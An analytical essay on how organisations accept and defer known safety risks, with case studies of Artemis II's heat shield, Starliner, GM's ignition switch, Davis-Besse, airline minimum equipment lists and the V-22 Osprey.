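In December 2024 NASA (2024) announced that Artemis II would carry four astronauts behind the heat shield already attached to their capsule, although that shield had the same weakness as the one on Artemis I. As an interim measure, NASA changed the capsule's return path. Orion spokesperson Kenna Pell, quoted in David's *The Artemis 1 moon mission had a heat shield issue*, explained that a shorter flight through the atmosphere would limit Orion's time in the harmful temperature range.

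NASA had also considered fitting a newer, more permeable shield. Keeping the old one cut the distance Orion could cover after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 to 1,775 nautical miles, according to *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74* (2026), which reprints an Ars Technica article. Controllers would therefore have fewer places to land the capsule if the weather turned bad. Capsules from Artemis III onwards would have permeable Avcoat, so NASA was accepting the risk for only one capsule on one kind of path, with a lasting repair already under way.

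### The objections, and the meeting in January 2026

According to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*, Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had spent much of his career researching heat protection, thought NASA was playing Russian roulette with the crew. He objected that NASA's models couldn't predict when a crack would start or how far it would spread. Reproducing the damage in a laboratory showed how it could happen, but not how bad it could get. This was a serious objection, particularly since NASA had already drawn a wrong conclusion from its tests once. Another flight without a crew would have answered much of it, but would have required another rocket and capsule.

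Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, called a meeting at headquarters in January 2026. He invited Camarda and Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with doubts about the shield, to question the engineers in front of reporters. The engineers presented a test of the worst case, in which large pieces of the shield came away. They had heated the bare structure behind the Avcoat for up to ten minutes, longer than the capsule would need, and concluded that the structure would hold and the crew would survive. Olivas was persuaded. Camarda still objected to flying with a workaround, but Isaacman expressed full confidence and went ahead.

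The test of the bare structure added a second, independent argument. If NASA was wrong about the trapped gas, the shorter path might not help, but the crew would still have some protection. With that test, the rationale was strong given what people knew before the launch. Its main weakness was that nobody had flown this shield on the new path, and the first flight to do so would carry a crew. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reported before the landing that NASA still thought some char loss was possible.

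Artemis II took off on 1 April 2026 and splashed down off San Diego on 10 April with its crew unhurt. In the first inspections, NASA (2026) found that far less char had come off than on Artemis I, and in smaller pieces, which matched the ground tests. Technicians began cutting samples and taking X-rays in August. By October, NASA had counted nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

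### What one safe return proves

The crew's survival on its own is weak evidence, like the survival of a single bypass patient. Suppose one engineer thinks such a flight has a 5% chance of killing the crew and another thinks 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two views after a success are the odds beforehand multiplied by how well each view predicted the success:

new odds = old odds × (0.95 ÷ 0.999) ≈ old odds × 0.95

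If a listener started out thinking both views equally likely, one safe flight would lower the probability of the 5% view from 50% to 48.7%. It would take 60 safe flights in a row, all under the same conditions, to bring the odds of that view down to 1 in 20. A single loss would multiply the odds by 50.

The recovered shield is much better evidence, because the damage to expect on it depended on which explanation was right. If gas had built up during the skip, as NASA believed, the shorter path should have left only a few damaged spots. If the damage had another cause, there was no particular reason to expect fewer spots. To use invented figures, if a count of ten or fewer had an 80% chance if NASA was right and a 5% chance if it was wrong, finding nine would multiply the odds in NASA's favour by 16. Hill called the shield's condition "highly satisfying". He was not a neutral judge, since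 he had led the review that endorsed the diagnosis, but the count doesn't depend on his opinion.

Even so, the inspection addressed only some of Camarda's concerns. It supports NASA's explanation of why char breaks off and its claim that the new path reduces this. It doesn't measure how likely a shield is to fail completely. Later capsules will need separate evidence because they will combine a different Avcoat with longer paths.

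### Reasons that should not persuade anyone

After Artemis I, NASA pointed out that the cabin had stayed at about 24°C and that a crew would have been safe. This is an argument from past success, and the arithmetic above shows that one successful flight is weak evidence. People made the same argument before the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia were lost. A past success is a good reason to go ahead only when somebody can explain why the system survived, how much margin was left, and why the next use will be no harder.

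A backup is a better reason to go ahead, provided it won't fail along with the thing it protects. Suppose each of two diesel generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of the failures come from something they share, such as contaminated fuel, both will fail together about once in 1,000. The NRC's staff noted that at nuclear plants, one of the emergency power supplies had sometimes been out of action when the outside power lines failed.

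People also tend to overestimate backups after a narrow escape. Gilligan told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in June 2013 that, as far as the FAA could tell, the aircraft's systems had contained the in-flight 787 failure within the battery. Two months earlier, the FAA had written in a directive that both 787 battery failures released flammable electrolyte and smoke and caused heat damage. The 787's safe landing does not prove that its original protections worked. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* blames Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission.

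The weight of the claim that nobody has proved a system unsafe depends on how hard people have looked for faults and what tools they used. GS Yuasa scanned its finished battery cells to check for debris trapped inside. When the NTSB visited the factory, it found that the scans' resolution was too low to show small debris or wrinkles in the windings, either of which can cause a short circuit. The company hadn't known that its scans could miss debris. Before accepting a clean result, a reviewer should ask whether the test would have found the fault if it had been there.

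Finally, a rationale that relies on a fix still in progress also has to explain what will protect anyone exposed before the fix arrives. The River Bend board accepted an expected solution as a reason to go ahead only if it would arrive before the reactor started up.

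## Who may accept the risk and who must be told

Somebody must sign a rationale for proceeding before it takes effect, and the larger the risk, the more senior that person usually has to be. Superiors judge a programme manager on cost and delivery dates, which gives the manager a reason to find a risk tolerable. A more senior executive can delay the programme or pay for a repair, and has to answer for the choice to people outside the programme. Asking for a senior signature also takes effort, so a team may prefer to reduce the risk instead.

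The drawback is that senior people know less about the hardware. They depend on the description they receive, and the team that writes it can avoid needing their approval by rating the risk a little lower.

### The military scale

The US military has one of the most explicit schemes of this kind, MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the September 2023 version as current. DeLuca and Vega (2024), two Defense Department officials, told a conference that reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard and that the department might revise it or adopt a non-government standard.

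Engineers first rate the severity of the mishap that a hazard could cause:

- **Catastrophic:** a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- **Critical:** a permanent partial disability, injuries that put three or more people in hospital, reversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
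- **Marginal:** an injury that costs somebody at least a day's work, reversible moderate damage to the environment, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- **Negligible:** anything less.

They then rate how likely the mishap is over the life of one item, such as one truck. The standard describes the levels in words and gives example figures in an appendix. Together the two ratings give a risk level, using a matrix that a presentation published by NDIA, a defence-industry association, reproduces:

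| Probability (example figures) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

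The risk level determines who may accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a service such as the Army, may accept high risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, may accept serious risks, and the manager of an individual programme may accept medium and low risks. In September 2026, the renamed Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed no amendments to the instruction.

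In July 2026 the Air Force redesignated its program executive officers as portfolio acquisition executives. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) treats the two terms as synonymous until the Air Force rewrites its policies. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs* says the change is meant to get weapons to the troops faster. The officials who sign for serious risks therefore also have a mandate to deliver faster, which weakens one reason for sending risks up to them.

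Somebody must accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it, and if the risk is serious or high, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must formally concur first. Gill (2012), in *ESOH Risk Acceptance Requirements and Scenarios*, recommends that this representative be about as senior as the person deciding whether to accept the risk, who may still refuse a risk that the users are willing to bear. An acceptance holds only for one configuration of the system and one way of using it. According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, somebody must accept the risk again if a change to the system raises it or if mishap reports show that it was larger than people thought.

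### An invented truck

Suppose the Army buys 2,000 trucks with a fuel line that can rub against the frame and start a fire in the cab. Engineers estimate a 1 in 2,000 chance that such a fire will kill the driver of a given truck during the truck's 20-year life. A death counts as catastrophic and a 1 in 2,000 chance counts as remote, so the risk is rated serious. The program executive officer may accept it if the drivers' representative agrees.

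Two years later, reports of damaged fuel lines raise the estimate to 1 in 500. The probability is now rated "occasional" and the risk "high", so the earlier acceptance no longer covers it. Either the Army's acquisition executive accepts the higher risk or the trucks stop running. Gill notes that commanders generally find grounding a fleet unacceptable. When they do, she recommends that the acceptance set a period for funding and making the repair, and that drivers and mechanics be told of the danger immediately.

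### What the matrix leaves out

The categories are very wide. Risks of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 900,000 both count as "remote", but across 2,000 trucks the first means one expected death and the second about 0.002. The top severity category has no upper limit, so a hazard that could kill one driver gets the same rating as one that could bring down a transport aircraft with 100 people on board.

Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), the safety rules of an Air Force test centre, calls a probability meaningless without a stated period of exposure. A chance of 1 in 500 over 20 years is about 1 in 10,000 a year. An analyst who entered the annual figure in the matrix by mistake would lower the truck's risk rating from high back to serious.

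Small risks also add up. If each truck had 40 independent hazards like the original one, the chance that at least one of them would kill somebody over the truck's life would be about 2%. A single hazard with that probability would be rated a high risk. But the program executive officer could accept the 40 hazards separately as serious risks, and the acquisition executive would never see the total of around 40 deaths across the fleet. The same thing can happen within one hazard. Arnold's analysts must list causes separately unless the same measures control them and they are equally likely. Listing them separately makes for better engineering, but four causes at 1 in 2,000 each are rated remote even though their combined probability is about 1 in 500. Someone therefore has to add up the accepted risks for the whole system, and the person who accepts the total should be senior enough for a risk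 of that size.

Arnold has a useful rule against being too optimistic about human error. It puts the chance of human error in safety-critical work at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so analysts must rate a mishap as at least "occasional" if a main protection against it depends on a person acting correctly. In the standard's matrix, any catastrophic hazard with that likelihood would be rated high. The FAA's assumption that 1 pilot crew in 100 would fail to handle a 737 MAX misfire was within Arnold's range, but nobody had tested the assumption.

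### Starliner before the launch

A senior official's approval doesn't help much if the official was given inaccurate information about the risk. NASA and Boeing accepted two risks before Starliner's crewed flight in June 2024, and they misjudged both.

The older one concerned the small thrusters that steer the capsule. On its first flight without a crew, in 2019, a timing error made the thrusters fire far too much, and ten of them stopped working. Three failed on the second flight, in 2022. Isaacman (2026) writes in *Message from Jared Isaacman*, a letter to NASA's staff, that the investigations of those flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as unexplained, and sometimes got even the immediate cause wrong. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*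 (2026). NASA still accepted the risk for the crewed flight. The investigators concluded that it had done so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", and had therefore misjudged how serious the risk was.

The newer risk was a helium leak. On 6 May 2024 a faulty valve in the rocket stopped the countdown, and while technicians replaced it, Boeing found a small leak in the system that feeds one of Starliner's 28 thrusters. Payload's *Boeing Found Yet Another Design Flaw in Starliner* reports that engineers blamed a single defective or badly fitted seal. Replacing the seal would have taken too long, and they were confident of completing the flight even if it failed entirely. On 24 May officials said they were comfortable flying with the leak and monitoring it, according to Bloomberg News' *Boeing, NASA Prepare to Fly Crewed Space Taxi With Helium Leak* (2024).

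While studying the leak, engineers found a "design vulnerability". In an unlikely combination of failures, the capsule could lose the eight thrusters that were its last backup for leaving orbit. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA, Boeing, ULA Decide to Proceed with Starliner CFT on June 1* (2024) describes the workaround, which used four thrusters in two burns of about ten minutes each, 80 minutes apart. The crew tested it, and Boeing promised to look for a permanent solution for later flights. NASA said it would launch only after "the entire community" had examined the flight rationale at a readiness review. Starliner took off on 5 June.

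Much of this met the standards of a good deferral. Managers had stated the fault, they had a workaround and a plan for a lasting fix, and the crew knew about the problem. But the case for flying with the leak depended on the other seals being good.

### What happened in orbit

The Space Review (2024) reported two more helium leaks after the Starliner capsule reached orbit and another two after it docked. Seven of the eight helium manifolds eventually leaked. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) gives the most probable cause as a seal material that the propellant's oxidiser degraded, which is a shared weakness rather than an isolated defect.

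The thrusters were the greater danger. When five failed on the approach to the station, Starliner could no longer move forward, and its crew had only limited control over where it pointed. Controllers got four working again and the capsule docked. The investigators praised the decision to continue, because backing away might have made the thruster problems worse. NASA had planned a flight of 8 to 14 days, but it lasted 93.

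### Who could decide?

NASA published the investigators' report on 19 February 2026. They had interviewed 66 people about how the decisions were made, and found that the commercial crew programme, the station programme and Boeing had overlapping roles, which made it unclear who had authority over what. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that NASA's safety panel traced part of the confusion to the agency's failure to declare a mishap during the flight, which the panel thought left staff unsure who owned the risk. The panel recommended making a prompt declaration compulsory. Isaacman admits that concern for the programme's reputation influenced the decision not to declare a mishap, although the costs were a hundred times the threshold for the most serious class. Spaceflight Now reports that by June 2026 NASA had revised the programme's governance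 to clarify responsibilities during missions.

Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes the investigators' account of how leaders came to dismiss unwelcome input. Leaders of the crew programme and Boeing kept signalling that they were ready to bring the astronauts home in Starliner. The technical authorities, whose job is to give independent engineering advice, felt undervalued or ignored, and others had to intervene before the programme did more analysis. Some interviewees suspected that habits from the space shuttle contributed. Managers had grown used to accepting the risk of return because shuttle crews often had no other way home, whereas Starliner's crew could wait for another capsule.

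Some staff also felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Engineers had faced the same reversal at the teleconference before the Challenger launch. Meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case one decided the crew's return.

Interviews may exaggerate how bitter the dispute over the return was, and the dissenters did prevail, since the astronauts stayed behind. But no comparable dispute had stopped the launch, and the pressure to fly had been building for much longer. Teams that always expect to fly soon have little time for long investigations, and The Space Review notes that for 41 months of the five years before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date.

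### Telling the people who bear the risk

The two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, knew about the leak and the workaround. Both were Navy test pilots, well able to judge such a problem, and they told the programme's manager "don't worry about us". However, nobody could have told them how serious the thruster risk was, because the managers did not understand it themselves. The astronauts' consent was therefore much less informed about the thrusters, which were the larger problem, than about the leak.

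Telling people about a risk respects their right to know, and it may also help them protect themselves or notice early signs of trouble. Explaining a risk to the person who will bear it is also a good test of whether the rationale is convincing. But a warning rarely removes much of the danger. Gill expects signs, training and protective equipment to reduce the risk only minimally, and Arnold doesn't accept them, even in combination, as the only main protection against a large risk.

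The Belmont Report (1979), which set out principles for US research on human subjects, says that consent requires information, comprehension and voluntariness. Many people exposed to an open risk lack at least one of these. A soldier may know all about the truck's fuel line and still have to drive the truck. The users' representative, a senior officer, concurs on the soldier's behalf, which gives some protection, but the soldier hasn't agreed to the risk. Passengers boarding a 737 MAX in early 2019 were free to take another flight, but didn't know the FAA's estimate of the risk. A driver hit by somebody else's defective car doesn't know about the defect and has no choice about being exposed to it.

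Others have to help decide whether the risk to such people is acceptable. In the US, for example, researchers may test emergency treatments on unconscious patients without their consent in some life-threatening conditions, but they must first consult the communities the patients will come from, publish their plans and get approval from an independent board. A maker of cars or software could similarly disclose an unresolved risk to a regulator with the power to reject it. Such review is a weaker safeguard than asking each person, so it is reasonable to demand a lower level of risk for bystanders than for test pilots.

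### The maker who knew: General Motors

Customers seldom get to approve a defect in advance, but they can sue afterwards. In most US states, a company is liable for injuries from a manufacturing defect even if it was careful. For a design defect, the injured person usually has to show that a safer design was reasonably available. The company may also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that it knew about or should have foreseen, and a jury may add punitive damages if the company consciously disregarded the danger. Even if the company gave a warning, courts can still find a design defective if the company could reasonably have made it safer. Carmakers must also notify the federal regulator within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists.

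In 2002 General Motors approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than its specification allowed. In cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position. This stalled the engine and disabled the power steering and airbags.

GM knew about the stalling by the time the Cobalt went on sale in 2004. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom the company hired to investigate, found that its engineers had classed it as a customer convenience problem because they did not realise it also disabled the airbags. This error largely determined who dealt with the problem. Committees discussed possible fixes in 2005 and rejected them as too slow, too expensive or only partly effective. GM instead sent dealers a bulletin advising drivers to take heavy items off their key rings. The bulletin did not mention stalling,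 a word that staff thought might attract the regulator's attention.

In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper linked GM's ignition switch to the failure of the airbags in a fatal crash. GM's investigators took years longer to make the connection, partly because an engineer had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, so newer cars seemed to have the same part as older ones. The recall began only in February 2014 and grew to about 2.6 million cars. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

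In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case, and admitted that it had failed to disclose a deadly defect to the regulator. Prosecutors said the concealment began in the spring of 2012, when some staff knew that the ignition switch could disable the airbags. Before then, much of the problem was that GM had misclassified the risk and no one person was responsible for it. The Valukas report describes a "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. From 2012 GM could no longer defend its delay as a deferral, because it understood the danger and drivers did not know about it.

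### Do written records make companies less candid?

Lawyers can object to writing all this down because a signed form stating that a product could kill somebody would be powerful evidence for a plaintiff. A rule requiring such forms may therefore discourage staff from looking for risks, or lead them to describe risks vaguely. Some evidence supports this objection. The economist W. Kip Viscusi (2000) gave mock jurors cases about dangerous car designs and found that a company that had analysed the risks and costs beforehand fared no better, and could face higher punitive damages. In a 2008 training presentation, GM told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety". Some staff told Valukas that they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the lawyers didn't want any.

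But avoiding records did not protect GM. An engineer working for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt took old and new switches apart and found the unrecorded change of 2006. Emails and testimony revealed much of the rest. The missing notes mainly made it harder for GM's own investigators to learn what their colleagues already knew. A record is damaging when it shows that a company knew of a danger and did nothing. If the company warns its customers, limits use and repairs the fault by a set date, the record becomes evidence that it took the danger seriously.

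This reply is weaker for a company that acted reasonably and was unlucky, because jurors, like the volunteers who judged the bypass surgeon, will know the outcome. The law can reduce that problem without hiding the danger from the people exposed. In US aviation, for example, people suing for damages may not use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence, but anyone can read them.

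## Setting limits and deadlines, and whether they are kept

An accepted risk is temporary only if the activity has to stop when the acceptance expires. That requires an interim measure, an expiry date, an owner responsible for the repair, and a consequence if the repair is late. For the hospital with the missing security patch, the consequence was switching the server off. The consequence is usually the hardest part to agree on, because it commits the organisation in advance to a loss it would rather avoid.

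### What an airliner may fly with broken

Airlines have the clearest working system for setting limits and deadlines on known faults. US regulators certify an aircraft on the basis that everything installed in it works, so in principle one broken landing light would ground it. But an airline may fly with certain items out of order if they appear on its minimum equipment list, which gives a time limit and any restrictions for each. An older FAA notice traces this exemption to 1953. FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), a circular for airlines, explains how the list works.

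Any item that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work before take-off. An airline can therefore fly with a fault that affects airworthiness only if someone has already shown that the aircraft is safe enough without the faulty item, even if nobody has proved the fault dangerous.

The manufacturer proposes a master list for each type of aircraft, and a board of FAA specialists develops the official version from it. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser. Anyone who wants to add an item must explain what would take over its function, how much its loss would add to the crew's work, and which further failure would then be the most serious. The list cannot include wings, engines or landing gear. Federal rules, in a copy published by LegalFix, also exclude required equipment that is essential for safety under all operating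 conditions.

The restrictions depend on what the broken item does. An aircraft without working de-icing equipment has to avoid icing conditions, and one without a landing light may have to stay on the ground at night. Some entries require mechanics to disconnect or secure the faulty part first. The FAA rejects vague entries, such as one that allows a fault "unless required" by the regulations. The airline has to state the specific limit, such as staying below 24,000 feet.

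Each item belongs to a repair category:

| Category | Time limit for the repair | Can the airline extend it without asking the FAA? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whatever the item's own entry gives | No |
| B | 3 days | Once, by up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | Once, by up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | No |

The time limit for a repair is counted from the day after the fault is discovered. If mechanics record a category B fault on the morning of 26 January, permission to fly with it ends at midnight on 29 January. An airline that extends a limit should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can withdraw the right to extend limits from an airline that abuses it. After the limit and any extension have passed, the aircraft may not fly until the item works again, except under a special permit.

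An invented example shows why the length of a repair deadline matters. Suppose an aircraft with two identical pumps flies ten hours a day, and each pump fails on average once every 10,000 hours. If one pump is already broken, the chance that the other fails before the repair is 0.3% over three days, 1% over ten days and 11% over 120 days. Without a deadline, the pump could stay broken for a year, and the chance would reach 31%. A 120-day limit is therefore suitable only if the aircraft can cope with losing both pumps.

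Several broken items can also make each other worse. The FAA expects a supervisor to review how many repairs an airline has put off on each aircraft, why each is late and when it will be done. Staff still have to judge for themselves how the faults might interact.

Airlines sometimes break these limits. According to the FAA, as reported by AviationPros, US Airways flew an Airbus A320 on 855 flights in 2008 and early 2009 with an engine repair outstanding. The airline could have deferred the repair for ten days, but it kept flying the aircraft for nearly eight months, including 51 flights after the FAA had pointed out the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA seeks $7 million in fines from American Airlines* reports that American flew two aircraft 58 times after putting off repairs to their autopilots. More recently, government auditors criticised the FAA's oversight of the regional airline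 SkyWest, and AVweb's *DOT Watchdog Faults FAA Oversight Of SkyWest Maintenance Practices* lists improper deferrals among their concerns. These cases don't show how often airlines overrun a limit, but an inspector can prove an overrun from two dates in a maintenance record, without showing that the flight was dangerous.

### The inspection deadline at Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also set a deadline for dealing with a known danger, but it let one reactor run past that date. In pressurised-water reactors, the control rods enter the reactor vessel through metal tubes, called nozzles, in its lid. Engineers had known for about a decade that the nozzles could crack lengthwise and leak. Early in 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the nozzles instead. Such a crack can sever a nozzle, and the pressure in the vessel would then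 blow the nozzle out, leaving a hole through which cooling water could escape.

In August the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order that would have forced the plant to shut down, but in late November they dropped it and accepted a compromise that let Davis-Besse run until 16 February. FirstEnergy agreed that until then it would run the reactor slightly cooler, which slows cracking, and keep its backup safety equipment available. The new date was almost exactly halfway between the two sides' original dates, so it looks more like the result of bargaining than of a safety calculation.

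The staff estimated that the cracking added roughly 1 chance in 20,000 of core damage per year of operation. The NRC's guidance on changes to a plant's licence normally ruled out anything that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year. At the staff's rate, the added risk over the 47 days between the deadline and the shutdown was only about 1 in 150,000. A short exposure is a legitimate reason to tolerate a higher rate, and the minimum equipment list relies on the same idea, but the argument depends on an accurate estimate of the rate.

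The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the decision in 2004. It concluded that the risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even so it exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepted. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down. Its staff used guidance meant for licence changes, did not always follow it, and kept little record of how they applied it.

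After the shutdown, workers found cracks in several nozzles. In early March, while repairing one of them, they discovered a cavity about the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid in the reactor cooling water leaking through the cracked nozzle had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only the lid's thin stainless steel lining, designed to resist corrosion and not to carry that load, still held back the pressure. The staff's estimate had covered a broken nozzle but not a corroded lid. Counting other faults found at the plant, the NRC later put the chance of core damage during the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000, about 120 times the earlier estimate.

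Staff had seen signs of the corrosion, including rust-coloured deposits of boric acid on the lid in 2000 and rust that repeatedly clogged air filters in the reactor building. The deposits had also kept FirstEnergy from inspecting the whole lid. In 1990 engineers had proposed cutting larger inspection openings, but the plant kept postponing the work. The NRC had also based its decision partly on false information. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the later date, and agreed to pay $28 million.

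The NRC's inspector general was harsher than GAO. In a December 2002 report, he concluded that the agency had made its decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He added that the agency seemed to require absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when the proper test was whether it still had reasonable assurance of safety. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the criticism and said his staff's decision was reasonable given what they knew.

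Meserve was right that nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity, and its discovery doesn't by itself make the decision a bad one. The corrosion had also taken years, so a December inspection would have found nearly the same hole. But the staff's estimate was above their own guideline before anyone looked at the lid. The inspection was also the only reliable way to check the estimate, so by postponing it the NRC had to rely on the company's word for longer.

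### Fifteen years of open risks on the Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its programme office has kept a formal assessment of each hazard in the aircraft's systems, so the Osprey gives better evidence than a single reactor of how often organisations resolve the risks they put off. Four Osprey crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members.

Of 79 assessments since 2010, the programme had closed 45, or 57%, when auditors counted them for GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025). It had not fully responded to the other 34. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, testimony to Congress by the GAO director responsible, explains how these stood in June 2025:

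- Nineteen were open, which meant that staff had identified the risk but had not yet analysed it or responded with a repair or a new procedure.
- Fifteen were in "monitor" status, which meant that staff were watching for trends before choosing a response. Six of these concerned hazards common to military flying, such as bird strikes, and the programme had accepted them for its whole life.

That leaves 28 serious and medium risks that the programme had neither resolved nor permanently accepted. Their median age was about nine years, and 17 were between 6 and 14 years old. Eight serious risks had been open for a median of ten years, according to Air Force Times (2025).

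These ages show that a risk could stay open for a decade without anything forcing the programme either to fix it or to accept it for good. They don't mean that the programme typically takes nine years to resolve a risk, because risks that engineers fix within months leave the list, while difficult ones accumulate. Calculating a typical time would require the closing dates of the other 45.

Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages the aircraft, published its own review on the same day as GAO, covering risks that could kill someone or destroy an aircraft. Newsday (2025), in an Associated Press report, gives the average age of these risks as more than 10 years, compared with 6 years for risks on the Navy's other aircraft. NAVAIR also counted 28 unresolved risks, but it defined them differently from GAO, so the lists differ. The Air Current (2025) reports that NAVAIR expected 12 of its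 28 risks to occur at least once per million flight hours, and that six of those 12 had already occurred, in 74 in-flight events.

Some of these risks led to deaths. NAVAIR examined 12 accidents of the most serious class from 2020 to 2024 and found that hazards already in its database had led to five of them, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025).

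### The clutch and the gears

The Osprey has an engine at each wingtip and a shaft between them, so that one engine can turn both rotors if the other fails. Sometimes a clutch slips, power shifts to the other side, and the clutch then grabs again. The sudden twisting force can wreck the transmission. The programme first saw this in 2010 and rated it a serious risk. It redesigned the clutch and changed its procedures and simulators, but didn't fully understand the fault. In June 2022 a clutch failure of this kind killed five Marines in California. NAVAIR found no effective protection against the worst outcome until 2023.

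The second fault is impurities in the steel of the transmission gears, which create weak points where a gear can crack. A broken gear brought down an Air Force Osprey off Japan in November 2023, killing eight people. The problem dates to 2006, and internal documents seen by The Air Current showed that NAVAIR had known of the risk for more than a decade without telling the units that flew the aircraft. Defense Department policy required the risk to be accepted before crews were exposed to it, but they had been flying with it for years when the programme office first formally assessed and accepted it in March 2024, four months after the crash.

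NAVAIR decided to replace the gears with ones made of purer steel. An internal assessment from December 2024 estimated that this would cut failures from impurities by 85%, but that the remaining rate would be above one catastrophic failure per million flight hours. If both estimates are right, the rate with the old gears was at least 6.7 per million. The risk will therefore remain in the "serious" category even after the replacement, so somebody will have to keep accepting it.

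Until the repairs are finished, the services are relying on interim measures. They grounded the fleet for about three months after the crash off Japan. Another gear broke in November 2024, though the aircraft landed safely. The services then restricted aircraft with newer gears, because most of these failures happen early in a gear's life. They have also begun installing sensors that monitor gearbox vibration.

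### When will the repairs be finished?

The review's targets are to complete the gearbox work by 2033 and to replace the assembly that contains the clutch by 2034 (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2025). In February 2026, however, a Marine Corps general told Congress that the plan was to have new gearboxes in every Osprey by 2027 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix*, 2026). Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades* gives the Marine Corps' date as January 2033.

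The later date looks more likely given the delivery rate. The three services had 429 Ospreys in June 2025, and each has two of these gearboxes, one for each rotor, or 858 in all. The manufacturer was delivering 12 a month. At that rate, the last would arrive around the beginning of 2032, about six years after the first installations in January 2026. By the end of 2027 there would be enough for only a third of the fleet, so production would have to roughly triple to meet the 2027 date.

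All of these are target dates, and missing one has not grounded the fleet. The programme first expected the new gears in summer 2025 and then moved the date to January 2026, while Ospreys kept flying under restrictions. NAVAIR said in a statement that the aircraft remains airworthy "under established controls". But its review warned that without immediate action on its findings, the existing timetable would make a catastrophe more likely, according to Breaking Defense's *GAO finds V-22 ‘serious accident’ rate shot up in 2023, 2024* (2025).

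Officials told GAO that the delays were due to difficult engineering and to funding that kept shifting as priorities changed. They also said the Marine Corps, which has 348 Ospreys, and the Navy, which has 29, didn't always agree on what to pay for first. GAO found that nobody had clear responsibility for periodically reviewing progress on the open risks and reporting it to the crews. Reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had produced recommendations but no way to track them, and the services carried out few of them.

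NAVAIR's new plan is better in this respect because it calls for the programme to review and revalidate its risks every year and to brief the people who fly the aircraft on any that are still open. A yearly revalidation works like an expiry date if the person who signs is free to refuse. The Pentagon agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations in December 2025, but GAO still listed every one as open in July 2026. *Marine Corps says Ospreys are getting a safety-focused overhaul* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps considers the aircraft safe and reliable, while GAO had yet to see a systematic way of dealing with its risks.

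### Does GAO blame the wrong things?

The defence analyst Robbin Laird (2025) argues in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* that accident rates have risen across many military fleets because of tight maintenance budgets, missing parts and crews who fly too little to stay in practice. On this view, GAO treats a general problem as if it belonged to one aircraft. Laird puts the Marine Osprey's rate of the most serious accidents at about 2.56 per 100,000 flight hours for 2015 to 2024, slightly below the Marine Corps average of 2.67. Elsewhere in the article he gives a ten-year rate of 3.4 and does not explain the difference. He also complains that GAO ignores the lives that a faster aircraft saves, for instance by getting wounded troops to hospital sooner.

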